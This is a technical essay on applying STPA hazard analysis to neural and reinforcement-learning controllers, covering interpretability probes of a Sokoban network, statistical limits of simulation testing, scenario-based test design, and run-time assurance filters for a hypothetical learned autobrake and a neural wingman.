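The network was trained by "model-free" reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the puzzle responds to moves. It has three layers with memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this kind play better with extra time to compute. This suggests planning, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

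Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network might represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the network does later, so the researchers could label a position only after watching the rest of the game.

They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe takes only the 32 numbers for one square as input and has 160 weights, 32 for each answer. "Never" is the right answer for many squares, so a probe could score well by always giving it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which is calculated separately for each answer and then averaged with equal weight.

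The probes did far better with the network's memory than with the raw picture of the board. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well helped a lot with the raw picture but hardly at all with the memory, so the network apparently stores the information about each square in the numbers for that square. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets.

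The routes also developed over time. Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved as the rounds went on. In some games, the network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in others it replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

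For the intervention test, the researchers built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The network normally takes the short one. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's weights for an answer to the numbers for a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. The routes were for the player in one set of puzzles and for a box in the other. Each set had 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random weights of similar size.

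| Where they intervened | Player's route: probe's weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for the player's route is strong in every layer. For the box's route in the first layer, the gap is only about 25 percentage points, and random weights succeeded nearly a third of the time, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the network in any way. Results with random weights also varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points across the five sets the researchers tried.

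They also examined versions of the network saved after every million moves during the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a version's plans, the more extra puzzles that version solved when given time to compute. This correlation supports the claim that the network uses its plans, though the intervention is more direct evidence.

### What a loss scenario requires of a decoded belief

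An analyst who wants to write "the autobrake stops braking because it represents the aircraft as stopped" needs a decoded belief that meets four conditions:

- it names a variable of the controlled process
- changing it changes the control action
- engineers know how the controller updates it
- it keeps its meaning outside the training conditions

The Sokoban study clearly meets the second, at least for the player's route. It meets the others only in part.

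Where a box will go next is closer to a process model than where the player will step next, because it is a prediction about the process, and STPA counts predictions among a controller's beliefs. The player's next step is part of the controller's own plans. Neither is a belief about the present state of the puzzle. The network receives the whole board as input, and each move has a fixed result, so it never has to infer a hidden state from unreliable sensors. The autobrake does, and many of its loss scenarios come from that problem.

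Bush and colleagues watched routes grow and improve, so they have some evidence of how the plans change. Their evidence that the network searches from both ends and evaluates what it finds comes mostly from examples of individual games. It doesn't show which input changes which part of the plan, which would be the most useful thing to learn about the autobrake. If the reading "stopped" follows wheel speed and ignores the inertial reference unit, engineers know that a wrong wheel speed can make the reading wrong.

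They also give examples of the network planning in puzzles unlike those it trained on, including boards with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and without the player. These examples show that the network can still plan after such changes, but not how often it does, which a hazard analyst would want to know. A probe for "moving" that works on dry runways may stop working on ice, where the analyst most needs it.

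The autobrake poses a further difficulty because its probe is trained on the true state of the aircraft, whereas the Sokoban probes were trained on the network's own later moves. Suppose the wheels lock on a wet runway and the probe reads "stopped" while the simulator shows the aircraft moving at 60 knots. Either the network has a false belief or the probe is wrong in this situation. Engineers can investigate by adding the probe's weights for "moving" to the network's activations during the skid. If the network then resumes braking, a false belief becomes much more likely. Engineers should leave skids out of the probe's training data, because a probe trained on them might pick up traces of the true speed that the network contains but does not use.

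Probing could distinguish Autobrakes A and B, which recordings of their commands could not. When the wheels lock, a probe should read "stopped" in A and "skidding" in B, and changing the internal state it reads should change the commands in each. The engineers would then know which repair to make.

Decoding a controller's beliefs may not work. Bush and colleagues knew where to look in the Sokoban network because it keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Few controllers have this layout. They have some evidence of planning in another game and in another type of network, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Richens and colleagues' theorem also gives less reason to expect something worth decoding in an autobrake than in a versatile neural autopilot.

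Reading the internals also requires conjecture. Bush and colleagues had to guess the two variables before they could look for them, because a probe detects only what it is trained to detect. For the autobrake, the required process model from step 2 supplies the obvious candidates. If a linear probe can't find one of these, the network may still store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the autobrake responds to the grooves in a runway, probing won't reveal this unless someone thinks to look for grooves.

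As with the tests, engineers must repeat this work whenever they retrain the network. The work is harder to begin on a physical design. Thompson ran a crude intervention test by fixing cells at constant values, but it did not show what the cells represented, if anything.

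## Testing in place of causal explanation

Engineers who can't reliably guess or read the autobrake's process model can still find out by experiment when the autobrake behaves unsafely. Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA, their adaptation of STPA to reinforcement learning, around such experiments. Testers disturb the controller's sensors, actuators and surroundings in a simulator and record which disturbances lead to unsafe behaviour. Engineers then retrain the controller on the conditions it handled badly.

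### Dividing the mission instead of the controller

Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller, usually called an agent, to maximise the total reward it can expect:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The rewards at successive moments are r₀, r₁ and so on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Designers usually put everything they want, including safety, into a single reward, so the finished agent has no separate module for landing or for avoiding trees that an analyst could examine on its own.

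Senczyszyn and colleagues define losses and hazards as usual, but replace the control structure with a list of the mission's subtasks. They look for subtasks by splitting the mission into phases, grouping situations in which the network's activations are similar, and asking experts where it divides naturally. The agent still trains on the whole mission, since good strategies may depend on balancing several objectives. Testers then put the trained agent into scenarios that contain one subtask and score it only on that subtask.

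For each subtask, the analyst lists unsafe actions under STPA's four headings. Testers vary the conditions within set ranges to find out when these actions occur.

| What the testers disturb | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to half the field of view blocked; delays of up to five frames |
| Actuators | Delays of up to five time steps; random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 |
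| Surroundings | Wind of up to 40 mph (18 m/s); fog; moving obstacles |

The testers look through the recorded runs for common patterns of failure and the conditions that go with them. Their findings lead to limits on where the agent may be used, changes in its training, or both. If wind spoils the landings, for example, engineers might train the agent in stronger winds or penalise hard touchdowns. They then repeat the analysis on the retrained agent until it meets the safety criteria.

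### A delivery drone in the wind

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and place its package within 0.5 metres of the target. Hazard H-1 is a violation of the minimum separation. The mission has three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

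They trained the agent for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. They then tested obstacle avoidance in 20 simulated flights, or episodes, per condition. In each flight, the drone started a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it.

| Wind | Successful flights past a single tree |
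|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

90% of flights succeeded with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the agent was "safe for deployment" in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s.

Their results contradict this. The drone broke the minimum separation even with a single tree and no wind. They note that this did not lead to a loss, but a hazard doesn't have to. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the nearest town, which is still a hazard. Flying too close to a tree in still air is also a hazard, because a gust could push the drone into the branches.

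The approved conditions also include one in which 5% of flights failed. A delivery through a forest passes many trees, and if the drone had an independent 5% chance of failing at each one, it would get past ten trees only about 60% of the time.

It is also hard to tell which unsafe action occurred. The four unsafe actions concern the broad action "Obstacle Avoidance", which the agent never commands as such, so a person has to infer it from the trajectory. A strong turn that begins too late (UCA-3) and a weak turn that begins on time (UCA-4) can bring the drone equally close to the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures in medium wind to UCA-4, but they describe turns that were too strong as well as too weak, and their definition of UCA-4 covers only the weak ones.

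The researchers then changed the training by adding 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they left the results for later work, citing lack of space. The loop is meant to remove weaknesses through retraining, and the study shows only that the tests can expose one.

### What twenty flights can show

If the drone succeeds in all 20 flights, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 14% of such flights. If the flights are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is 13.9%.

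*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical systems, gives the general formula. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Fifty trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. To support a failure rate below p at the same confidence level, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure, or about 3,000 for one failure in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p. The drone succeeded in 19 of 20 trials at 4.5 m/s, so the upper bound on its failure rate at that speed is about 22%.

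*CORE-RL* (2026) describes a way of certifying reinforcement-learning agents as black boxes that uses the exact calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The usual textbook approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. It estimates the margin of error from the observed success rate s as

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

If all 20 flights succeed, s is 1 and the margin is zero, even though 20 flights can't prove that the drone never fails.

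The exact calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution of conditions, so the *CORE-RL* procedure resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each one. Trials on real machines are harder to keep independent. Twenty landings by one aircraft on one runway in one afternoon share the same tyres, weather and perhaps a sensor fault, so they amount to fewer than twenty independent trials. The bound also holds only for the conditions from which the testers drew the episodes. For example, a thousand clean landings on a dry runway give no bound for a wet one.

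Small samples are still enough to detect large effects. If wind made no difference to the drone, there would be only about a 1 in 1,600 chance that all nine failures would occur at 9 m/s and none in still air. But the further drop from 55% to 40% at 18 m/s could easily be chance. If the drone were equally reliable in both sets of 20 flights, a drop at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time.

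After retraining, engineers have to tell whether the new agent is better than the old one. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each agent. A test that lets engineers stop early when the difference is clear can reduce this number by up to 32%. RL-STPA's 20 flights per condition would be too few to detect most improvements of this size.

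Repeated retraining can also produce a clean test result by luck. An agent that fails 5% of the time will pass 20 flights in a row about 36% of the time. If engineers test three such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. They can guard against this by keeping some test conditions out of training and running the final test on many more flights.

### Conditions and causes that tests miss

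Trials cannot show the effect of a condition that stays the same in all of them. The drone results cover changes in wind and in the arrangement of trees. RL-STPA also provides for sensor noise, actuator delays and fog, but Senczyszyn and colleagues report no results for these. They acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases and that it assumes a faithful simulator.

The table lists eight kinds of disturbance, which at five levels each give 390,625 combinations. Flying each combination 20 times would take nearly 8 million flights. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and for that they need some idea of what might go wrong.

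Step 4 of STPA also asks for causes, and Senczyszyn and colleagues admit that their method finds mainly statistical correlations between conditions and failures. This is slightly too modest where the testers set the condition themselves. They changed the wind and kept the tree the same, so they can say that the wind caused the extra failures in the simulator. But they can't say how. There are several possibilities:

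- The agent can't tell how strongly the wind is blowing, so it turns as it would in still air.
- It detects the wind but has learned the wrong response.
- It gives the best possible command, but the motors are too weak to carry it out.

A better sensor might solve the first problem and retraining the second. Neither would help if the motors were too weak, which is plausible at the highest wind speed. The mission rules limit the drone to 15 m/s. If that limit applies to its speed through the air, no controller could fly it forwards into an 18 m/s headwind. In Thomas's classification of loss scenarios, the fault would then lie in the process and not in the agent. Senczyszyn and colleagues chose retraining because they judged that the agent had met too little wind in training. However, all three explanations would produce the same test results.

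Engineers who know the cause of a failure can predict failures in conditions they haven't tested. The drone's success rate drops sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and without knowing the cause, engineers can find where only by flying more tests. If they knew the motors were the problem, they could calculate the wind speed at which thrust becomes insufficient and how that speed would change with a heavier package.

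### Deriving tests from unsafe actions

The best reply to these objections is that STPA's first three steps give testers a list of dangerous situations, so they don't have to search blindly. Leveson and Thomas also include test cases among the uses of the loss scenarios from step 4.

Khastgir (2021), in *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*, turned such a list into tests for a driverless low-speed shuttle. One unsafe action is that the shuttle's path planner doesn't brake when the shuttle is moving and there is an obstacle in front. The tester varies the shuttle's speed and the obstacle's position, which come from the context of the unsafe action, along with factors from the loss scenario. In Khastgir's example scenario, the planner treats the path as clear because the data from every sensor arrives equally late, and the delay goes unnoticed because the readings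 agree with one another. The tester therefore also varies the length of the delay and which sensors it affects.

A tester without this scenario would probably delay one sensor at a time. The readings would then disagree, which might alert the system, and the tester could miss the more dangerous case in which all the readings are wrong together.

Khastgir's analysis of the shuttle started with 12 control actions and produced 70 unsafe actions, 250 parameters and more than 3,000 test scenarios. He argues that the number of miles an automated vehicle drives matters less than whether they are "smart" miles. The slides don't include the number of faults found with the scenarios, so their only support for his argument is that the method produces a manageable set of tests.

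Khastgir's rule for judging a test is harder to apply to an opaque controller. He takes the false belief in the loss scenario, or the reason for it, and negates it to get the pass criterion. For the shuttle, the detector must report an obstacle whenever one is in its path. A tester can check this because the shuttle has a separate detector that sends its results to the planner. If a single network did both the detection and the planning, there would be no such message, and the tester would have to use the constraint derived from the unsafe action, that the shuttle must brake in time.

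Abdulkhaleq and Wagner automated more of the work in *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016). They built a simulated adaptive cruise control from Lego robots, in which one robot keeps a safe distance behind another. Its process model has three variables with five values each, giving 125 combinations for each command. They reduced these to 25 by pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from different variables to appear together at least once. They then identified 32 unsafe scenarios, drew a chart of the controller's safe behaviour, and had a program generate tests from the paths through it.

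Pairwise coverage reduces the number of combinations to test from 125 to 25, but it can miss an unsafe action that requires particular values of all three variables.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's chart represents what the controller should do, so analysts could also draw one for an opaque controller, but it would be harder to use. One of their tests begins with the controller in "Resume" mode, 120 centimetres behind the other robot and travelling at 44 centimetres per second. A tester can give a neural controller that distance and speed but can't put it into "Resume" mode, which it may not have. The best substitute is to supply the readings that normally lead up to that situation, for example by having the robot in front stop and drive off again.

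In their results, one search method produced 24 tests that covered all 32 safety requirements but exercised only 53% of the transitions in the chart. Full coverage meant only that at least one test touched each requirement.

### A test set for the learned autobrake

In UCA-4, for example, the autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. The context and the loss scenarios from step 4 show what to vary in the tests.

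| Source in the STPA analysis | What the tester varies | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the aircraft is above taxi speed | Speed when the wheels lock | 40, 60, 90, 120 knots |
| Context: the aircraft is in its landing roll | Weight of the aircraft | Light, medium, heavy |
| Scenario: locked wheels | Runway surface | Dry, wet, icy |
| Scenario: locked wheels | How long the wheel speed reads zero | 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 seconds |
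| Scenario: locked wheels | How many wheels lock | One, half, all |
| Scenario: late feedback | Delay in the wheel speed signal | None, 0.2, 1 second |
| Scenario: crosswind landing | Weight-on-wheels switches | Agree, disagree |

The pass criterion comes from constraint C-4. Until the aircraft reaches taxi speed, the braking command must not stay below a set level for longer than a normal anti-skid release. The simulator supplies the aircraft's true speed. Engineers have to set the permitted release time with care, because a limit that suits a dry runway might fail a good autobrake on ice, where wheels take longer to spin up again.

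The seven variables have 2,592 combinations. Pairwise coverage would need only about 20 of them, but it might never combine ice, a long zero reading and all wheels locked, which is the case that most resembles a stopped aircraft. The locked-wheel scenario indicates that speed, surface, duration and number of wheels are likely to act together, so testers can run all 144 combinations of these four and choose the other three variables at random for each landing. Running each combination 21 times takes 3,024 landings. The random choices and small variations in the sensor readings are essential because a deterministic network responds identically to identical landings, so repeating one adds no evidence.

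If the autobrake passes every test, its average failure rate over landings like those tested is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This approach can require far fewer tests than random testing. If wheels lock in one landing in a thousand, and the autobrake releases the brakes early in fewer than one in a thousand of those, locked wheels cause fewer than one early release per million landings. Random testing would need about 3 million landings to establish the same limit, and few of them would involve a skid.

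This calculation is valid only if the estimate of how often wheels lock is good, the simulated skids resemble real ones, and the failures aren't concentrated in a few combinations that are common in service. Each combination had only 21 landings, so the autobrake could fail up to 13% of the time in one of them and still pass. If icy runways with all wheels locked make up most of the real cases, testers need thousands of landings in that combination.

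If the autobrake fails a test, the tester learns which inputs produced the unsafe action, such as a zero reading from all wheels for two seconds or more. Engineers can use the same landings to check a repair, provided they add others that they did not use to design it.

The table still contains only variables that someone connected with a hazard. To look for others, testers can vary things that should make no difference, such as the vibration in the wheel speed signal or the time of day, and check whether the braking changes. This could reveal that the autobrake brakes late on smooth runways, even if no one suspected it. The method works only if the simulator reproduces the relevant detail. A simulator that treats every runway as smooth would give the autobrake the same vibration-free signal on every landing, and engineers would not see how it responds to runway grooves until it was on a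 real aircraft.

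## Limiting the component from outside with run-time assurance

Tests of the learned autobrake lose much of their value whenever engineers retrain it. Engineers can instead put a component they understand between the autobrake and the brakes, without having to explain how the autobrake works.

### Designing controllers around an unreliable part

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, recommend this approach for all software that contains a machine-learning model. They treat the model as inherently unreliable and use STPA to decide which controllers to put around it. These include automatic checks on the model's output, people who monitor the system, staff training and government regulation.

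Hong and colleagues' example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. It had almost no controllers apart from its developers' written instructions to the language model, so there was little control structure to analyse. They listed the losses and hazards, invented controllers for some of the hazards, and drew the result as a new control structure. They looked for controllers that would prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe.

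They then applied steps 3 and 4 of STPA to the new controllers. One was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, and they found that nothing ensured an operator would check it regularly or keep responding after too many notifications. They found this flaw without knowing anything about how the language model worked internally.

A second language model did much of the work of listing 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders and 1,159 hazards, which Hong and colleagues merged into 50. Some of these are not hazards in the Handbook's sense. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing controller, not a dangerous state, so it assumes the remedy. Hong and colleagues' example shows how to find candidate controllers, but not how well those controllers work.

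An operator watching a dashboard would be too slow to correct an autobrake. The outer controller has to act within a fraction of a second, and engineers want proof that it will act in time.

### The safe set

Run-time assurance (RTA) puts a separate monitor between a controller and the process it controls. The monitor checks each command and changes or replaces any that would break a safety limit.

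*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a run-time assurance system saved an F-16 and its student pilot in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS needed data about the aircraft and the terrain, but not about what the pilot believed.

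A monitor can supervise a neural network in the same way. The monitor's guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time they retrain the network.

Suppose the monitor has to keep an aircraft from rolling off the end of the runway after landing. The state x consists of the distance d to the end of the runway and the speed v. The command u is an acceleration, which is negative for braking. U is the set of commands the aircraft can carry out, and the hardest possible braking is −a.

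Engineers write each safety requirement as a function φ(x) that is zero or positive when the aircraft meets the requirement. Here φ(x) = d, because the aircraft must not pass the end of the runway. The constraint set contains every state that meets the requirement:

C_A = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}

An aircraft 10 metres from the end at 20 m/s is still in the constraint set, but no command can keep it on the runway. The safe set, C_S, is smaller. It contains only states from which some available command can keep the aircraft in the constraint set from then on. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres at full braking, so the safe set is

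C_S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, where h(x) = d − v²/(2a)

The function h is the length of runway that would remain after an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a car driving towards a wall.

### The barrier constraint and the nearest safe command

The monitor has to prevent h from falling below zero. It does this with a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the margin may shrink:

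ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under command u, and α is an increasing function that engineers choose, with α(0) = 0. When the margin is zero, the constraint requires ḣ to be at least zero, so the margin can't shrink further. When the margin is large, α(h) is large too, so the constraint allows the aircraft to use up runway quickly. A steeper α makes the monitor intervene later and more abruptly.

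To calculate ḣ, engineers need a model of how the state changes:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

The function f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes what the command adds. The barrier constraint then becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

L_f h is the rate at which f changes the margin, and L_g h is the effect of each unit of command on that rate. On the runway, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/a. If engineers choose α(h) = 0.5h, with time in seconds, the constraint on a moving aircraft is

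u ≤ a(0.5h/v − 1)

Engineers can't use the distance d alone as the margin, because a command changes the speed immediately but the distance only afterwards. L_g h would then be zero, and the constraint would place no limit on the command.

Finally, the monitor chooses the permitted command that is closest to the one from the network:

u_act = argmin ‖u − u_des‖², over all u in U that satisfy the barrier constraint

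The network's command is u_des, and u_act is the command that reaches the brakes. The double bars denote the size of the difference, and "argmin" means the value of u that makes that size smallest. If there are several safety requirements, u must satisfy a barrier constraint for each.

The table below shows the results for an aircraft moving at 20 m/s with a = 5 m/s² if the network wrongly commands no braking.

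| Distance to runway end | Margin h | Highest permitted u | Command sent to the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | No braking |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | No braking |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

If the network had commanded braking at 4 m/s² from 60 metres, the command would have passed through unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues call this method active set invariance filtering. An older design, the Simplex architecture, switches to a backup controller when the main controller's next command would take the system out of the safe set. Auto GCAS also switches, always to the same roll and pull-up. Switching is easier to verify than filtering, but it is more abrupt, and the system can alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

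Engineers often can't find a formula for the safe set of a complicated system. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state that the network's command would lead to, and allow the command only if the manoeuvre ends safely. Even the backup controller can be opaque, because the monitor checks each manoeuvre it generates. If a new one fails, the system follows the last one that passed. This method's reliability depends on how accurately the simulation matches the real system.

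### STPA of a neural wingman

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) present what they describe as the first application of STPA to a neural controller under run-time assurance. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a safety pilot. It would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft.

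In their control structure, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to an RTA filter. The filter changes any command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or take it out of the test area. The filtered command goes to a selector, which passes on either that command or the safety pilot's. A third safeguard, the envelope protection monitor, switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on airspeed, or if the pilot asks for control.

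The analysis led Hobbs and colleagues to add feedback signals, including ones that show the pilot the network's status and which controller the selector has chosen. They also decided that the crew's interface should check new boundaries for the test area before sending them to the filter.

They recorded the network's unsafe actions as follows.

| Unsafe action by the network | Recorded cause | Requirement |
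|---|---|---|
| Gives a command that would cause loss of separation or control, leave the permitted airspace, or harm the pilot or aircraft | Training that did not consider safety constraints | Penalise violations in training, train with an RTA filter in place, or both |
| Gives no command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Does not send data to the recorder | A design flaw or too little time | Check the data and the time available; alert the crew if recording fails |
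| Gives a command too early or too late | The network is out of step with the airframe and the filter | Synchronise them, for example with a shared clock |

The first row covers nearly everything a learned controller might do wrong, but it gives only one cause, which concerns the network's training. That cause does not help engineers identify which situations in flight are dangerous. The network's table has no scenario in which the network misjudges the lead's speed or ignores a correct position report. Hobbs and colleagues describe these tables as work in progress. They list wrong sensor data separately, as an unsafe output of the airframe that could mislead both the network and the filter. Their remedy is for the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view outside.

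The analysis produced five requirements for the network, compared with sixteen for the filter and its connection to the selector. Several of the sixteen come from causes that an engineer can trace in detail:

- The filter must work throughout the range of conditions that the envelope protection monitor permits.
- It must check its inputs against their recent history and the aircraft's limits, and warn the pilot if they are unreasonable.
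- It must finish its calculation in time for each command.
- It must use the units that the selector expects, because a speed in feet per second could pass for one in knots.
- It must warn the pilot if it can't find a safe command.

Another requirement is that the crew's interface check for an existing violation before anyone switches the filter back on in flight. The mathematical guarantee applies only to an aircraft that starts inside the safe set, so it does not hold if the two aircraft are already too close when the filter starts.

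### The process model inside the monitor

The filter needs its own process model, but it doesn't need the network's. For the runway, the filter's model consists of d, v and a. The assumed deceleration a is a belief, just as an industrial controller's fixed settings are. Engineers can read it in the program and ask what would happen if it were wrong.

Suppose the aircraft is moving at 20 m/s and the filter assumes that it can slow down at 5 m/s². It then needs

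20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If the runway is wet and the true deceleration is only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres. A switching monitor that waits until 40 metres remain will let the aircraft leave the runway at about 14 m/s. The network could have caused this by failing to brake, but the monitor would have failed to prevent it because of its own false belief. The gradual filter in the earlier table also fails, because it applies no braking until the aircraft is 80 metres from the end, where full braking would have to begin at once.

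Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial that safety guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. One remedy is to add an unknown disturbance w to the model, specify the set W of values it could take, and require the barrier constraint to hold for all of them. In the runway example, this means assuming the lowest plausible deceleration. If engineers set a to 2.5 m/s², the filter will protect an aircraft on a wet runway, but it will also intervene on dry runways when the aircraft has plenty of room to stop.

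Unnecessary interventions can make a monitor less useful. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers classified an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could succeed. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

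The analyst can apply step 4 of STPA to the rest of the filter's process model in the same way.

| What the filter relies on | How it could be wrong | What engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has landed | The wheels hydroplane and give no touchdown signal | Add a way of detecting touchdown that does not use the wheels |
| Speed v | Locked wheels read zero | Use ground speed from the inertial reference unit |
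| Distance d | The navigation system has the wrong runway | Have the crew confirm the runway before landing |
| Possible deceleration a | The runway is wet or the brakes are worn | Assume a lower value, or update it from measured deceleration |

The error in speed is especially dangerous. If the filter's value for v is zero during a skid, the margin h equals the whole remaining distance and the barrier constraint permits every command, including releasing the brakes. If the network uses the same wheel speeds, one wrong signal could make both the network and the filter fail.

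The filter must also determine whether the aircraft has landed, because its fallback is to brake. The BSCU's required process model still needs this entry when the autobrake is learned, but engineers can now put it in a program they can inspect. They can also examine the program with mathematical proofs and automated checks, which are generally easier to apply to a monitor than to a network because the monitor only has to ensure safety.

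### Hazards a filter does not cover

A filter enforces only the constraints that engineers give it. In the wingman study, the filter has no information about jet wash, the disturbed air behind the lead aircraft, which could make the wingman lose control. The filter could steer the wingman into the jet wash while preventing a collision. Hobbs and colleagues knew about this hazard and chose to leave it out of the filter. They use training penalties to discourage the network from flying close to the lead's recent path, and otherwise leave the problem to the safety pilot. A hazard that nobody has thought of would also be missing from the filter.

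For the autobrake, the runway constraint does not prevent uneven braking (UCA-6). Engineers would have to add a limit on the difference between left and right braking, and check that some command can always satisfy both constraints. If the brakes on one side fail, there may be no such command, because the aircraft might need full braking on the other side to stop in time, which would pull it off the runway.

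The filter must also be able to measure the state. This is fairly easy for an aircraft's speed but harder for an obstacle that the aircraft can detect only with a camera. If a neural network identifies the obstacle, part of the monitor's process model is opaque again. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that learned components have significant error rates because they are statistical and often have incomplete information. Designers may add another learned component to detect when a system has left the conditions it was built for, but that component will also make errors.

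Run-time assurance also needs a safe fallback. An aircraft on a runway can stop, but one in the air has to do something else, such as fly in a circle known to be clear of obstacles. If the crew abandons a takeoff above V1, the filter may have no safe command to choose. A filter can't limit a passive part, such as the optimised bracket, because the part issues no commands.

Run-time assurance also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller can meet the requirements. This is a strong objection to using it for the autobrake. A filter that detects landing and tracks speed, remaining runway and available braking is already close to a conventional autobrake. The learned component would need another justification, such as shorter stops on wet runways. Run-time assurance is easier to justify for a neural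 autopilot, because keeping two aircraft apart is much simpler than flying in formation.

### Certification and flight tests

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examine whether a neural controller with an RTA filter could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Without a filter, the reasoning behind the criteria has the form

C_v ∧ V_v, therefore V_p

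C_v stands for verified properties of the controller, V_v for verified properties of the vehicle, and V_p for the required safety of the vehicle. The symbol ∧ means "and". Engineers generally can't establish C_v for a complex network. With a filter, the reasoning becomes

C′_v ∧ R_v ∧ V′_v, therefore V_p

R_v stands for verified properties of the filter. C′_v and V′_v are properties of the controller and vehicle that may be easier to verify, because the filter prevents unsafe commands.

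Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the criteria and found two requirements that a complex network couldn't practically satisfy by the usual methods. One is to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazardous events, and the other is to plan how to verify all of the system's functions. For these, they wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The main claim is that the combined system keeps the vehicle within its safety constraints even when the network gives an unsafe command. Below it are claims that every command passes through the filter, that the filter's method works, and that engineers derived the barrier constraints correctly.

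The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. STPA tables provide some of the support for the safety requirements, but much of the other evidence concerns the filter's model of the world. Engineers must show, for example, that their models of the vehicle and of outside disturbances are good enough, and that the vehicle follows commands closely enough. For the autobrake, they would need evidence for the assumed deceleration on a wet runway.

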